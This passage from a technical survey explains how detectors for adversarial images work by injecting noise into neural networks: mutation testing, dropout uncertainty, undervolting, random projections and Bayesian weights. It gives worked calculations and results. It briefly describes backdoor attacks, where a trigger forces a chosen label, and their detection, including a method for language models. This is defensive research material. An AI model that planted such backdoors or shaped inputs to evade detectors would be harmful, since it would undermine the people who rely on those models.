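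The best-known method of this kind is model mutation testing, by Wang and colleagues. The same group developed nMutant, which mutates the image instead. They took their mutants, which are altered copies of the network, from *DeepMutation* (2018), a toolkit that imitates programming faults in a network and rates a set of test images by how many of the faulty mutants they expose. A test image exposes a mutant if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant doesn't. Images near a decision boundary expose the most mutants, so they make good tests. Wang and colleagues used the same fact to judge the images themselves, treating any image that exposes many mutants as suspect.

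### Four ways to make a mutant

*DeepMutation* defines eight operators that alter a trained network without retraining it. Wang and colleagues used four of them, because the other four didn't suit the architectures they studied. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, no offset, and inputs 1 and 3 can show what each operator does. Before any change, its weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0.

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces randomly chosen weights with random numbers. If the 2 becomes 0.6, the sum is −2.4 and the output is still 0.
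- Weight shuffling rearranges a neuron's incoming weights. With −1 and 2 in place of 2 and −1, the sum is 5, and so is the output.
- Neuron switch exchanges the weights of two neurons in the same layer. If the neighbour's weights are 1 and 1, this neuron now outputs 4 and the neighbour outputs 0, while the next layer goes on treating each as before.
- Neuron activation inverse multiplies a neuron's weights by −1. The sum becomes 1 and the neuron, previously silent, outputs 1.

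The two groups define Gaussian fuzzing differently. In *DeepMutation*, the new weight is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the old one, so the two are usually close. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, it is drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole layer, so it doesn't depend on the old weight. Their version changes a few weights drastically and leaves the rest untouched.

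Neuron activation inverse permanently changes the network, so despite its name it is not a form of activation noise. *DeepMutation* describes it as reversing the sign of a neuron's output before the activation function, which can be done by multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and any offset by −1. Once the operator has picked its neurons, the mutant reverses the same ones for every image and gives the same answer each time it runs on the same image. Activation noise takes new random values on each forward pass and leaves the stored network unchanged.

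The mutation rate is the share of individual weights that Gaussian fuzzing changes, or the share of neurons that the other three operators change. Wang and colleagues count 236 neurons in LeNet, the MNIST network, so activation inverse at a rate of 0.05 reverses 12 of them. GoogLeNet, the CIFAR-10 network, has 7,914 neurons, so a rate of 0.005 reverses 40.

### Screening the mutants and counting label changes

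Mutants must keep at least 90% of the original network's accuracy because a badly damaged network will change the label of almost any input, which makes it uninformative. LeNet scored 98.3% on the test images and GoogLeNet scored 90.5%, so their mutants needed about 88.5% and 81.5%, respectively. Wang and colleagues collected 500 mutants that passed for each operator and mutation rate.

The rule limits the average rate at which mutants relabel clean images, but not the rate for any single image. Wang and colleagues also drew their 1,000 clean images from the test set they had used for screening, so these images may look slightly more stable than new ones would.

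The table gives average label change rates at the mutation rates Wang and colleagues chose for their detector, which were 0.05 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The label change rate here is the percentage of accepted mutants that change an image's label.

| Dataset | Operator | Clean | FGSM | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Activation inverse | 3.88 | 54.54 | 59.07 | 27.73 | 50.30 |
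| MNIST | Gaussian fuzzing | 2.49 | 55.02 | 62.36 | 25.87 | 51.60 |
| MNIST | Weight shuffling | 3.83 | 51.46 | 57.56 | 21.03 | 46.37 |
| MNIST | Neuron switch | 0.89 | 48.91 | 56.51 | 15.87 | 42.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation inverse | 5.05 | 27.87 | 47.75 | 33.95 | 47.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian fuzzing | 2.89 | 20.71 | 41.69 | 26.59 | 45.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight shuffling | 2.01 | 12.88 | 29.42 | 18.42 | 32.63 |
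| CIFAR-10 | Neuron switch | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Mutants relabelled adversarial images from every attack far more often than clean images. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool images changed label more often than FGSM images, which fits the boundary hypothesis better than the MNIST results do. Carlini-Wagner images still changed label less often than the hypothesis suggests.

Wang and colleagues divide the label-change rate for adversarial images by the rate for clean images. This quotient is largest at low mutation rates. For JSMA images on CIFAR-10, under activation inverse, it was 13 at a mutation rate of 0.003 and 7.7 at 0.007, because stronger mutation raises the small clean rate proportionally more. But a large quotient isn't enough to make a good detector. Neuron switch gives a quotient of 23 for the same attack at a mutation rate of 0.005. Yet fewer than one mutant in 200 changes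 the label of the average JSMA image, so a detector could run hundreds of mutants without finding a change.

### The sequential test, worked through

Like nMutant, Wang and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. The test needs a threshold for the label change rate. They couldn't know the rate that a future attack would produce, so they based the threshold on clean images, multiplying the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average clean rate by ρ. Under activation inverse on CIFAR-10, that interval is 5.05% ± 0.91%, so the threshold is 5.96% with ρ = 1, the most sensitive setting.

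The test has an indifference region around the threshold, where it does not distinguish between high and low rates. This region extends a tenth of the threshold in each direction, so the test compares the rates at its two ends, p_low = 5.364% and p_high = 6.556%. The ratio R is the inverse of nMutant's, with the lower rate in the numerator, so a small value suggests that the image is adversarial. With both error bounds again at 0.05, the test flags the image when R falls to 1/19 and clears it when R reaches 19.

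Each label change multiplies R by p_low/p_high, which is 0.9/1.1, or 9/11. Each unchanged label multiplies it by (1 − p_low)/(1 − p_high), which is 0.94636/0.93444, or about 1.0128. One label change therefore offsets about 16 unchanged labels.

Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions and give the typical number of mutants. For an image that 47.75% of mutants relabel, the average JSMA rate, the logarithm of R changes on average by

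0.4775 × ln(9/11) + 0.5225 × ln(1.0128) ≈ −0.0892

per mutant. It has to fall by ln 19, about 2.944, so the test flags the image after about 33 mutants. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Image | Label change rate | Outcome | Mutants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mutant relabels it | 100% | Flagged | 15 |
| Average JSMA | 47.75% | Flagged | about 33 |
| Average Carlini-Wagner | 33.95% | Flagged | about 49 |
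| Average FGSM | 27.87% | Flagged | about 63 |
| No mutant relabels it | 0% | Cleared | 233 |

These figures are for a detector that updates R after every mutant. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode recalculates R only after a mutant changes the image's label, so a detector that followed it literally would never accept an image as normal if no mutant changed its label.

Clearing an image takes more mutants than flagging one because the threshold is close to the average rate at which mutants relabel clean images. An image with that average rate, 5.05%, would need about 1,500 mutants, three times as many as Wang and colleagues made. Few clean images are likely to have that rate, though. The average can be 5% when mutants relabel a minority of clean images often and the rest almost never.

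That minority causes the false positives. R tends to fall for any image whose rate exceeds about 5.9%, whether or not an attacker has altered it. The threshold comes from a confidence interval that describes how precisely Wang and colleagues know the average, not how widely individual images vary around it. Measuring more clean images would narrow the interval, lower the threshold and produce more false positives. As with nMutant, the 5% error bounds don't limit the share of clean images that the test flags.

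### How many attacks it caught, and how many clean images it flagged

The table gives results at ρ = 1. The detection rates are averages over the attacks and over unaltered test images that the network misclassified, which Wang and colleagues count as adversarial.

| Operator | MNIST detection | MNIST false positives | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-10 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% | 26.0% |
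| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 15.4% |

Activation inverse needed the fewest mutants to detect adversarial images, 74 on average for MNIST and 86 for CIFAR-10. Neuron switch needed 303 on CIFAR-10, where its mutants hardly ever changed a label. Wang and colleagues recommend activation inverse or Gaussian fuzzing.

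The detection rates of 96.4% and 90.6% came with correct decisions on only 89.7% and 74% of clean images. So many false alarms are a serious weakness where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were adversarial, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with 2,574 of the 9,900 clean images, so only about one in 29 flagged images would be adversarial.

A higher ρ reduces these false positives but misses more attacks and uses more mutants. Wang and colleagues tried values up to 2 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, and advise a low value where safety matters most. They also found that the method worked better on more accurate networks, whose mutants relabel fewer clean images. *DeepMutation* reports consistent results. It made mutants by altering 1% of the weights or neurons, or whole layers. Mutants of a LeNet with 97.0% accuracy misclassified 4.4% of the test images that the original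 had classified correctly, compared with 11.5% for a CIFAR-10 network with 78.3% accuracy.

These were strong results for 2018. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, the method did better than input noise on some attacks and worse on others. But both networks were small, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Reruns by other groups

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the method on other kinds of images in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*. They applied Gaussian fuzzing only to the fully connected layers, made 100 mutants of each network, and measured how well the label change rate separated Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.976 on MNIST, 0.939 on traffic signs, and 0.849 and 0.925 on two face recognisers. They had to adjust the size of the noise for each dataset because networks differ in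 how much mutation they tolerate.

Jin and colleagues mainly studied backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the network during training so that a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of the image, produces a chosen label. Clean images keep their correct labels. Under mutation, images with a trigger were more stable than clean ones, while adversarial images were less stable. Jin and colleagues attribute this to distance from the decision boundary. One trigger has to work on every image, so it pushes most of them far past the boundary, whereas an adversarial change is fitted to one image and can stop just past it.

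They therefore proposed testing each image twice. The first test mutates the model lightly and flags an image as adversarial if its label change rate is high. Images that pass are tested again with much heavier mutation. Most clean images change label at this level, so a low rate suggests a backdoor. The AUROC for the second test ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. *BDMMT* (2023) applies the same idea to backdoors in language models.

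The result for backdoors suggests that a high-confidence adversarial image should be hard to catch with light mutation, because it also lies well past the boundary. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *GGT* by rerunning model mutation testing on larger networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They allowed up to 100 mutants per image because they considered the 500 allowed by Wang and colleagues too many for practical use. The detection rate was 74.7% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN. It fell to 58.7% and 32.6% for adversarial images that the network classified with a probability above 0.9.

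Part of the shortfall comes from the limit on mutants. At the CIFAR-10 settings above, a test that stops after 100 mutants will typically flag an image only if at least 20% of them relabel it. If the test stops after 20, at least 15 of them must do so. With at most 20 mutants, Chen and colleagues found that the method caught almost no high-confidence images. The label change rate performed better than the capped test. On SVHN, activation inverse separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the attack.

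Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to the mutants. A mutant that must stay accurate after a small random change will have decision boundaries very close to the original's, so hundreds of such mutants are largely redundant. Their alternative removes about 95% of a network's connections, following the pattern of a sparse random graph, and retrains what is left. Retraining restores the accuracy but moves the boundaries. With about 30 of these pruned networks per image, the detection rate was 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. On high-confidence images, the rates were 94.3% and 91.7%, respectively. The detector still counts label changes, but it now does so across separately trained networks instead of adding noise to fixed weights. *HASI* (2021) also addresses high-confidence attacks, by adjusting the amount of noise in the model to the classifier's confidence.

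The count may also be hard to repeat. *MuFF* (2025), a later paper on software testing, reports that predictions from mutants made with DeepMutation++, a successor to the original toolkit, vary a great deal from one random draw to the next. Activation inverse, the operator with the best detection rates, showed consistently high disagreement. On some tasks, most kinds of mutant had still not given stable results after 100 draws. A detector may therefore pass a borderline image with one batch of mutants and reject it with another. Reusing one stored batch would make the verdicts consistent, but they would still depend on which batch was drawn.

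Software testers still use these operators. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) uses all four, plus one that blocks a neuron's output. The main complaint in that field is that the mutants are unrealistic. According to *TensorMutation* (2026), an earlier study by the same group found that mutants from DeepCrime, a rival toolkit, resembled real programming faults more closely than those from DeepMutation++. Realism matters little for detection, where a mutant only has to move the boundary by a useful amount.

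Weight noise has also found a use outside security. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) uses it to tell AI-generated images from natural ones. It measures an image's sensitivity as

sen(x) = ‖∇_θ f(x; θ)‖²_F

where f(x; θ) is the feature vector that a network with weights θ computes from image x. The expression adds up the squares of the derivatives of every feature with respect to every weight. If every weight receives independent noise with a small standard deviation σ, the features move by an expected squared distance of about σ² sen(x). Unlike the label change rate, this quantity registers movement that leaves the label unchanged.

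### Noise in a few chosen layers

Model mutation testing spreads its changes across the network regardless of which layers are most useful, whereas Wang, Liu and Chang (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, choose the layers first. Their method, layer-directed discriminative noise injection, adds different amounts of noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measures the label change rate for natural and adversarial images. The layers with the most informative differences between the two rates become the "dominant" layers, and the detector injects noise into them to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones step by step.

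The difference between how often noise relabels adversarial images and how often it relabels clean ones matters more than the rate for adversarial images alone. Suppose noise in one layer relabels 60% of adversarial images and 40% of clean ones, while noise in another relabels 45% and 4%. The second layer is the better choice because the difference is 41 percentage points instead of 20. Adding noise to both layers would relabel many clean images because of the first layer.

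Wang, Liu and Chang designed their detector for AI chips, so they used networks with weights reduced to 8 bits. They tested it on ImageNet, a much harder dataset than MNIST or CIFAR-10, against a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Their best reported result was for MobileNet, a compact network for phones and similar devices, where the detector caught 88.00% of adversarial images with about 5% false positives. They describe both rates as well ahead of advanced defences at the time.

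The false positive rate is far lower than the 26% that model mutation testing produced on CIFAR-10, but the choice of layers may not be the reason, because the datasets, networks and attacks all differ. A universal pattern isn't fitted to any one image, so it won't necessarily push each image only just past the decision boundary. Closeness to the boundary is therefore a less obvious explanation for the detector's success than it would be for DeepFool.

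Other work suggests that some layers matter more than others. Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers for the first few layers assigned adversarial images to their original class, while those for deeper layers assigned them to the wrong class. For the face recognisers, which had 16 layers, they used only the last five because the first few carried no useful information. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on the similar hypothesis that an attack's effect on the activations often grows sharply across a few consecutive layers.

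A defender can choose the layers once if that growth happens in the same layers for most attacks. Otherwise, a detector that uses layers chosen with one attack may miss others. Wang, Liu and Chang's detector carries this risk because they need adversarial images to choose the layers, whereas Yun and colleagues fit and calibrate theirs on clean images alone.

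## How do detectors that inject noise inside the network work?

Activation noise changes the activations directly while the network runs, rather than through the weights. Some detectors described as injecting noise into the network instead randomise the weights, and others measure the activations in a random way without changing them.

### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times. Their score is the variance of the outputs,

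U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ·yₜ − ȳ·ȳ

where yₜ is the list of class outputs on run t, ȳ is the average of these lists over all T runs, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. U(x) is the sum of the variances of the individual class outputs. Feinman and colleagues use their mean, which ranks images in the same order.

Suppose that half the runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, and the other half assign 0.3 and 0.7. The average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The first term of the formula is 0.70 and the second is 0.52, so U(x) is 0.18. If every run gave 0.99 and 0.01, U(x) would be zero.

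Gal and Ghahramani had shown that training with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The variance across runs therefore estimates how unsure the network is. Feinman and colleagues expected this uncertainty to be high for adversarial inputs because they thought attacks push images away from the kind of data the network learned from.

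Their networks applied dropout only near the end, after the last pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the grid of activations). The layers before that point give the same result on every run, so a defender can compute them once and repeat only the last few layers. With input noise, the defender has to rerun the whole network, because the noise changes the activations from the first layer on.

The table shows how often an adversarial image had higher uncertainty than the clean image it came from. BIM, which is like PGD but starts from the clean image, appears in two versions. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued well past the decision boundary.

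| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the label change | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

These figures compare each adversarial image with its clean original, which a defender doesn't have, so they are not detection rates. The 4.0% is still a serious problem, because it means that when BIM continued past the boundary on CIFAR-10, dropout almost never made the output vary more than it did for the clean image. A detector that flags high uncertainty would rank these images as safer than clean ones. Yu and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues found the same reversal with input noise, so moving the noise inside the network doesn't by itself solve the problem of high-confidence attacks.

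Feinman and colleagues dealt with it by also estimating, without noise, how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the images from the longer BIM attack had a lower density than their clean originals. A logistic regression on both measurements, trained with adversarial examples, reached an overall AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. This test was harder than usual because the detector also had to accept images with ordinary random noise. For the longer BIM attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.954, probably mostly because of the density estimate.

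The method needs a network with dropout layers. The review *Adversarial Examples* calls this a drastic limit because batch normalisation, a newer training technique, gives better results than dropout. Researchers still use dropout uncertainty in specialised systems. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222, and the uncertainty under attack rose from 0.278 at a budget of 0.001 to 0.555 at 0.05. This is the opposite of the result for the longer BIM attack, so a larger budget doesn't always lower the uncertainty. Some clean images that the landmine classifier labelled correctly also had high uncertainty, which would cause false positives. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) reports higher dropout uncertainty when an attacker adds false points to data from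 LiDAR, a laser scanner that maps a vehicle's surroundings. That model was trained only on genuine data.

### Matching the noise to the model's confidence

Dropout uncertainty treats every image alike, whereas *HASI*, by Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, sets the amount of noise separately for each image. The name stands for hardware-accelerated stochastic inference. The detector compares the class probabilities p from a run without noise with the probabilities q from a noisy run. It uses the same L₁ distance as Yu and colleagues' noise criterion,

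D = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0 if the two lists are identical and at most 2. If noise changes the probabilities of three classes from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, then D is 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.07 = 0.80, even though the label stays the same.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image without noise and record the probabilities. The highest of them is the model's confidence.
2. Choose the amount of noise from the confidence, with more noise for a more confident prediction.
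3. Run the image again with that much noise and compute D.
4. Pass the image if D is below a low threshold, and flag it if D is above a high one.
5. If D lies between them, make another noisy run and compare the average D over all noisy runs with a second pair of thresholds.

Samavatian and colleagues turned to adaptive noise after fixed noise worked poorly. They had injected fixed noise into all the activation layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and tested it on a sample of 1,000 clean and adversarial images. At a noise level of 10%, the distances were small and almost identically distributed for clean and adversarial images. At 90%, the distances were larger, but they still overlapped too much for a threshold to separate the two groups.

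Softmax helps explain this. With two classes and a margin of 7, the leading class has a probability of 0.9991. Noise that cuts the margin to 5 lowers this to 0.9933, so D is only 0.012. The same shift takes a margin of 1 to −1, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and gives a D of 0.92. Under fixed noise, D therefore depends largely on confidence. Light noise barely changes the output for a confident adversarial image, and noise heavy enough to change it also disrupts the output for clean images that the network was less sure about.

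Adaptive noise adds heavy noise only to images with confident predictions, and it separated the groups best in the same test. It effectively compares each image with others of similar confidence, which helps only if confident wrong predictions are more fragile than equally confident right ones. Closeness to a flat boundary can't explain that difference, so Samavatian and colleagues use the pocket hypothesis instead. But part of the separation could have a simpler cause. If the adversarial images in the sample had more confident predictions on average than the clean ones, they also received more noise, and more noise alone increases D.

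To save computation, the finished system randomly drops weights instead of adding noise to the activations. Each filter, a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image, gets a random sparsification rate. The system looks up the threshold for that rate in a precomputed table and ignores every weight in the filter below that threshold. The rates are random, but a given rate always removes the same weights. This is weight noise, drawn anew for each run, so the detection rates below don't measure how well activation noise works.

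Samavatian and colleagues compared HASI with feature squeezing, a detector that uses no randomness. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and measures how much the network's output changes. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for some of the attacks. Each attack targeted either the class the network ranked next most likely or the one it ranked least likely. The high-confidence attacks used κ = 70 against VGG16 and κ = 140 against ResNet50.

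| Attack and target | Squeezing, VGG16 | HASI, VGG16 | Squeezing, ResNet50 | HASI, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L₀, next | 100% | 67% | 100% | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂, lower confidence, next | 84% | 91% | 89% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂, high confidence, next | 6% | 84% | 48% | 89% |
| EAD, high confidence, next | 4% | 78% | 45% | 88% |
| EAD, high confidence, least likely | 4% | 93% | 81% | 84% |
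| Reported average | 55% | 86% | 79% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 6% | 3% | 6% |

HASI's main advantage is on high-confidence attacks, which squeezing rarely detected on VGG16. At the widest gap, HASI detected 93% and squeezing 4%. Squeezing did better on the L₀ attack, probably because smoothing removes isolated altered pixels. The ResNet50 averages somewhat overstate HASI's advantage, because squeezing had half as many false positives there. The reported averages also differ from the averages of the 14 attack variants that Samavatian and colleagues list, which are 90% and 94% for HASI and 67% and 86% for squeezing. HASI is ahead on both networks in both sets of averages.

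Attackers had to change the input more to achieve high confidence. Raising κ from 10 to 70 against VGG16 increased the size of the L₂ attack's change from 1.69 to 7.43. HASI's running time depends heavily on the hardware. On a graphics processor, which handles irregularly missing weights badly, it took 6 to 20 times as long as an ordinary run, but on an accelerator built to skip those weights it took only 1.6 to 2 times as long. Samavatian and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the design, with mixed results.

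### Computing errors from a low-voltage chip

Members of the same group found a source of noise that saves energy. In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021), they create the noise by running a chip slightly below its safe voltage. Signals then take longer to travel through the circuits, and some arrive too late, which flips a bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. If the voltage is only a little too low, the chip makes occasional errors but keeps running.

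The detector runs each image once at normal voltage and once at low voltage, and flags it if the two labels differ. The errors caused by low voltage can also change the labels of clean images, so Majumdar and colleagues first retrain the network briefly on the device with less than 0.6% of the training data. They compute the outputs at low voltage, so the network adapts to that chip's errors, and update the weights at normal voltage. Without this step, an error rate of 2% reduced accuracy on clean images to almost zero. After retraining, about 80% of clean images still passed.

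The average detection rate over ten attacks was 90% for VGG16 on ImageNet and 77% for DenseNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, raising the error rate from 0.02% to 2% increased detection from 81% to 97%, but at 2% the detector also flagged about a fifth of clean images. At about 7% false positives, the detector caught 85% of attacks on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-10. A simple form of feature squeezing caught 79% on ImageNet and 85% on CIFAR-10. The two methods together caught 92% and 90%, with two to three percentage points more false positives.

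These results come from simulated errors, because the test chip's processor shared a power supply with the circuits that ran the network and often crashed at the voltages that produced errors. Majumdar and colleagues flipped bits deliberately instead. For the main results, they used a software model and flipped bits in the outputs of the convolutional layers, so this is a test of activation noise. They also injected errors into the hardware and found that accuracy on clean images fell in the same way.

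A real chip might behave differently, because its errors tend to recur in the same places. Repeated runs would then be more like rerunning one mutant than adding fresh noise each time, so averaging them would help little. The detector uses only one low-voltage run anyway. This extra run doubles the running time but increases energy use by only about 70%.

Both this detector and HASI were better at catching attacks aimed at an unlikely class. In one set of ImageNet results, undervolting detected 100% of the examples from all four attacks when they aimed at the least likely class, and 92% to 96% when they aimed at the next most likely class. It detected 76% of examples from DeepFool and 70% from FGSM, which succeed with any wrong class. HASI caught more of the attacks aimed at the least likely class in 12 of 14 comparisons. An attack usually needs a larger change to reach an unlikely class,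 which may leave more for the noise to undo. Roth and colleagues similarly found that stronger attacks were easier to detect with input noise.

### Random projections of the activations

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020) run the network only once, without noise. They take the activations z of the last hidden layer, 512 numbers in one of their networks, and multiply them by a matrix R of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The result, Rz, reduces the 512 numbers to 16.

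For each class, the detector stores a prototype, the average activations of a few clean images of that class. It applies the same R to the prototypes and the image's activations, finds the prototype closest to the image, and records that prototype's class. It repeats this with new matrices, for a total of eight projections in the main experiments. The score is the share of projections that agree on the most common class, and the detector flags the image if this share is below a threshold. If the closest prototype is "dog" in five projections and "cat" in three, the score is 0.625.

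The method relies on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. A prototype that is much closer than the rest should therefore stay closest in nearly every projection, but when two are almost equally close, small distortions will often reverse their order.

For example, suppose a clean image is at distance 5 from one prototype and 10 from another, and an adversarial image is at distances 9 and 10. Suppose also that the two prototypes lie in perpendicular directions from each image. A projection to 16 numbers changes which prototype is closer 0.4% of the time for the clean image and about a third of the time for the adversarial one. All eight projections therefore agree 97% of the time for the clean image and 4% of the time for the adversarial one. A projection to 128 numbers works less well as a test because it preserves the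 distances better. It changes which prototype is closer to the adversarial image only about 12% of the time, so all eight projections agree 37% of the time.

The experiments follow this pattern. For PGD inputs on SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.957 with 16 numbers to 0.779 with 128. More projections raised the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10, from 0.770 with two to 0.964 with eight and 0.980 with 32. With 16 numbers and eight projections, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98 for five attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was between 0.74 and 0.79 for the same attacks, even with 32 projections and a larger set of clean images for setting up the detector.

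Drenkow and colleagues set up the detector without adversarial images, and it adds little computation because the network runs only once. But of the clean images, they counted only those that the network labelled correctly, which removes many of the images most likely to cause false positives. The detector was also weaker when the attacker aimed at a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.89 for three such attacks, and about 0.52 for FGSM. The detector may do worse on targeted attacks because an attack that moves the activations close to the target's prototype leaves little disagreement for the projections to reveal.

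### Noise in one place, measurement in another

A detector can add noise at one point in the network and measure its effect at another. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) uses random weights and looks for unusual activations. In a Bayesian neural network, training learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and every run draws new weights from these distributions. This doubles the number of parameters, because each weight has a mean and a spread. Unlike a mutant, a Bayesian network has learned how much each weight can vary.

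The BATER detector runs an image through the network several times and collects the activations of selected hidden layers. For each layer, it compares the distribution of these activations with that of clean training images from the predicted class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. A logistic regression then uses the distances from all the selected layers to classify the image as clean or adversarial. Training the regression and choosing the layers both require examples of adversarial images.

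On CIFAR-10, BATER's AUROC was 0.980 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.995 for FGSM and 0.971 for PGD. On a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes, it was 0.941, 0.989 and 0.976 for the same attacks, in the same order. But at a 1% false positive rate, BATER detected only 14.6% of Carlini-Wagner inputs on the ImageNet subset.

Li and colleagues tested whether the randomness mattered by applying the same detector to an ordinary network of the same design. For PGD inputs on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for each class ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with random weights and from 0.410 to 0.729 with fixed ones. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the AUROC ranged from 0.929 to 1.000 with random weights and from 0.874 to 0.967 with fixed ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because Bayesian training also changes what the network learns. Li and colleagues also derived an inequality under which random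 weights can only increase the difference between clean and adversarial outputs, if a first-order approximation of the network's gradient holds.

High-confidence attacks didn't weaken BATER. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for Carlini-Wagner inputs rose from 0.980 to 0.999 as the attack's confidence parameter κ went from 0 to 10, and was 0.995 at κ = 20. BATER checks for activations that are unusual for the predicted class rather than for outputs that change easily, so it can still detect an input far past the decision boundary. But the best layers for detecting high-confidence attacks differed from the best layers for ordinary Carlini-Wagner inputs, and Li and colleagues chose them knowing which attack would be used. A defender who had prepared only for the ordinary attack might do worse.

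Recent work has also combined noise on the input with measurements inside the network. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, add Gaussian noise to an image K times and compute the covariance matrix of the features,

Σₓ = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (fₖ − f̄)(fₖ − f̄)ᵀ

where fₖ is the list of activations in the next-to-last layer for noisy copy k, and f̄ is their average. The matrix records how much each feature varies under noise and which features vary together. USAD tests a batch of images at once, by comparing these matrices with those of a clean reference set. It also compares how widely the features of the two sets spread without any noise.

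The measurement without noise was better at detecting ordinary attacks. For batches of ten PGD inputs on CIFAR-10, with false alarms limited to 5%, it flagged every batch on its own, while the noise measurement flagged 49%. The noise measurement reached 100% with batches of 50. When only a fifth of the images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, the measurement without noise flagged 78% of batches on its own, but only 35% when combined with the noise measurement. Zhou and colleagues found the noise measurement more useful against attackers who knew the detector. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical images, also adds noise to the input. It reports that random noise moves predictions for clean X-rays in no particular direction, and that images near the limit of the model's certainty are the most sensitive to the noise.

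Two other 2026 methods put noise on the activations but test models rather than inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random numbers into a classifier's final part, in place of the activations an image would produce, to find models with backdoors. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add Gaussian noise after every layer's activation function to study what a trained model has learned.

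### Internal noise for classification

Other methods inject noise inside the network to classify adversarial images correctly rather than to detect them. Parametric noise injection, by He, Rakin and Fan (2019), adds Gaussian noise to weights or activations, and the amount of noise is learned during adversarial training. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues (2018), keeps a random subset of each layer's activations, where larger ones are more likely to be kept, and scales up the subset to compensate for those removed. Random spiking extends dropout by replacing activations with random values instead of zeros during training.

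A robust classifier should give the same answer despite the noise, whereas a detector needs noise to affect adversarial images differently from clean ones. Training a network to withstand internal noise might therefore help detection by making its outputs on clean images more stable, which is how noise training helped Huang and colleagues' input-noise detector. But it could also harm detection by making the outputs on adversarial images more stable.

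*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer defence that perturbs the image but averages features inside the network. The defence shifts the image by up to d pixels in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies including the original. It runs each copy through the network as far as a chosen layer, undoes the shift in the resulting features, and averages them. The shifts can follow a fixed list, so the method doesn't require randomness.

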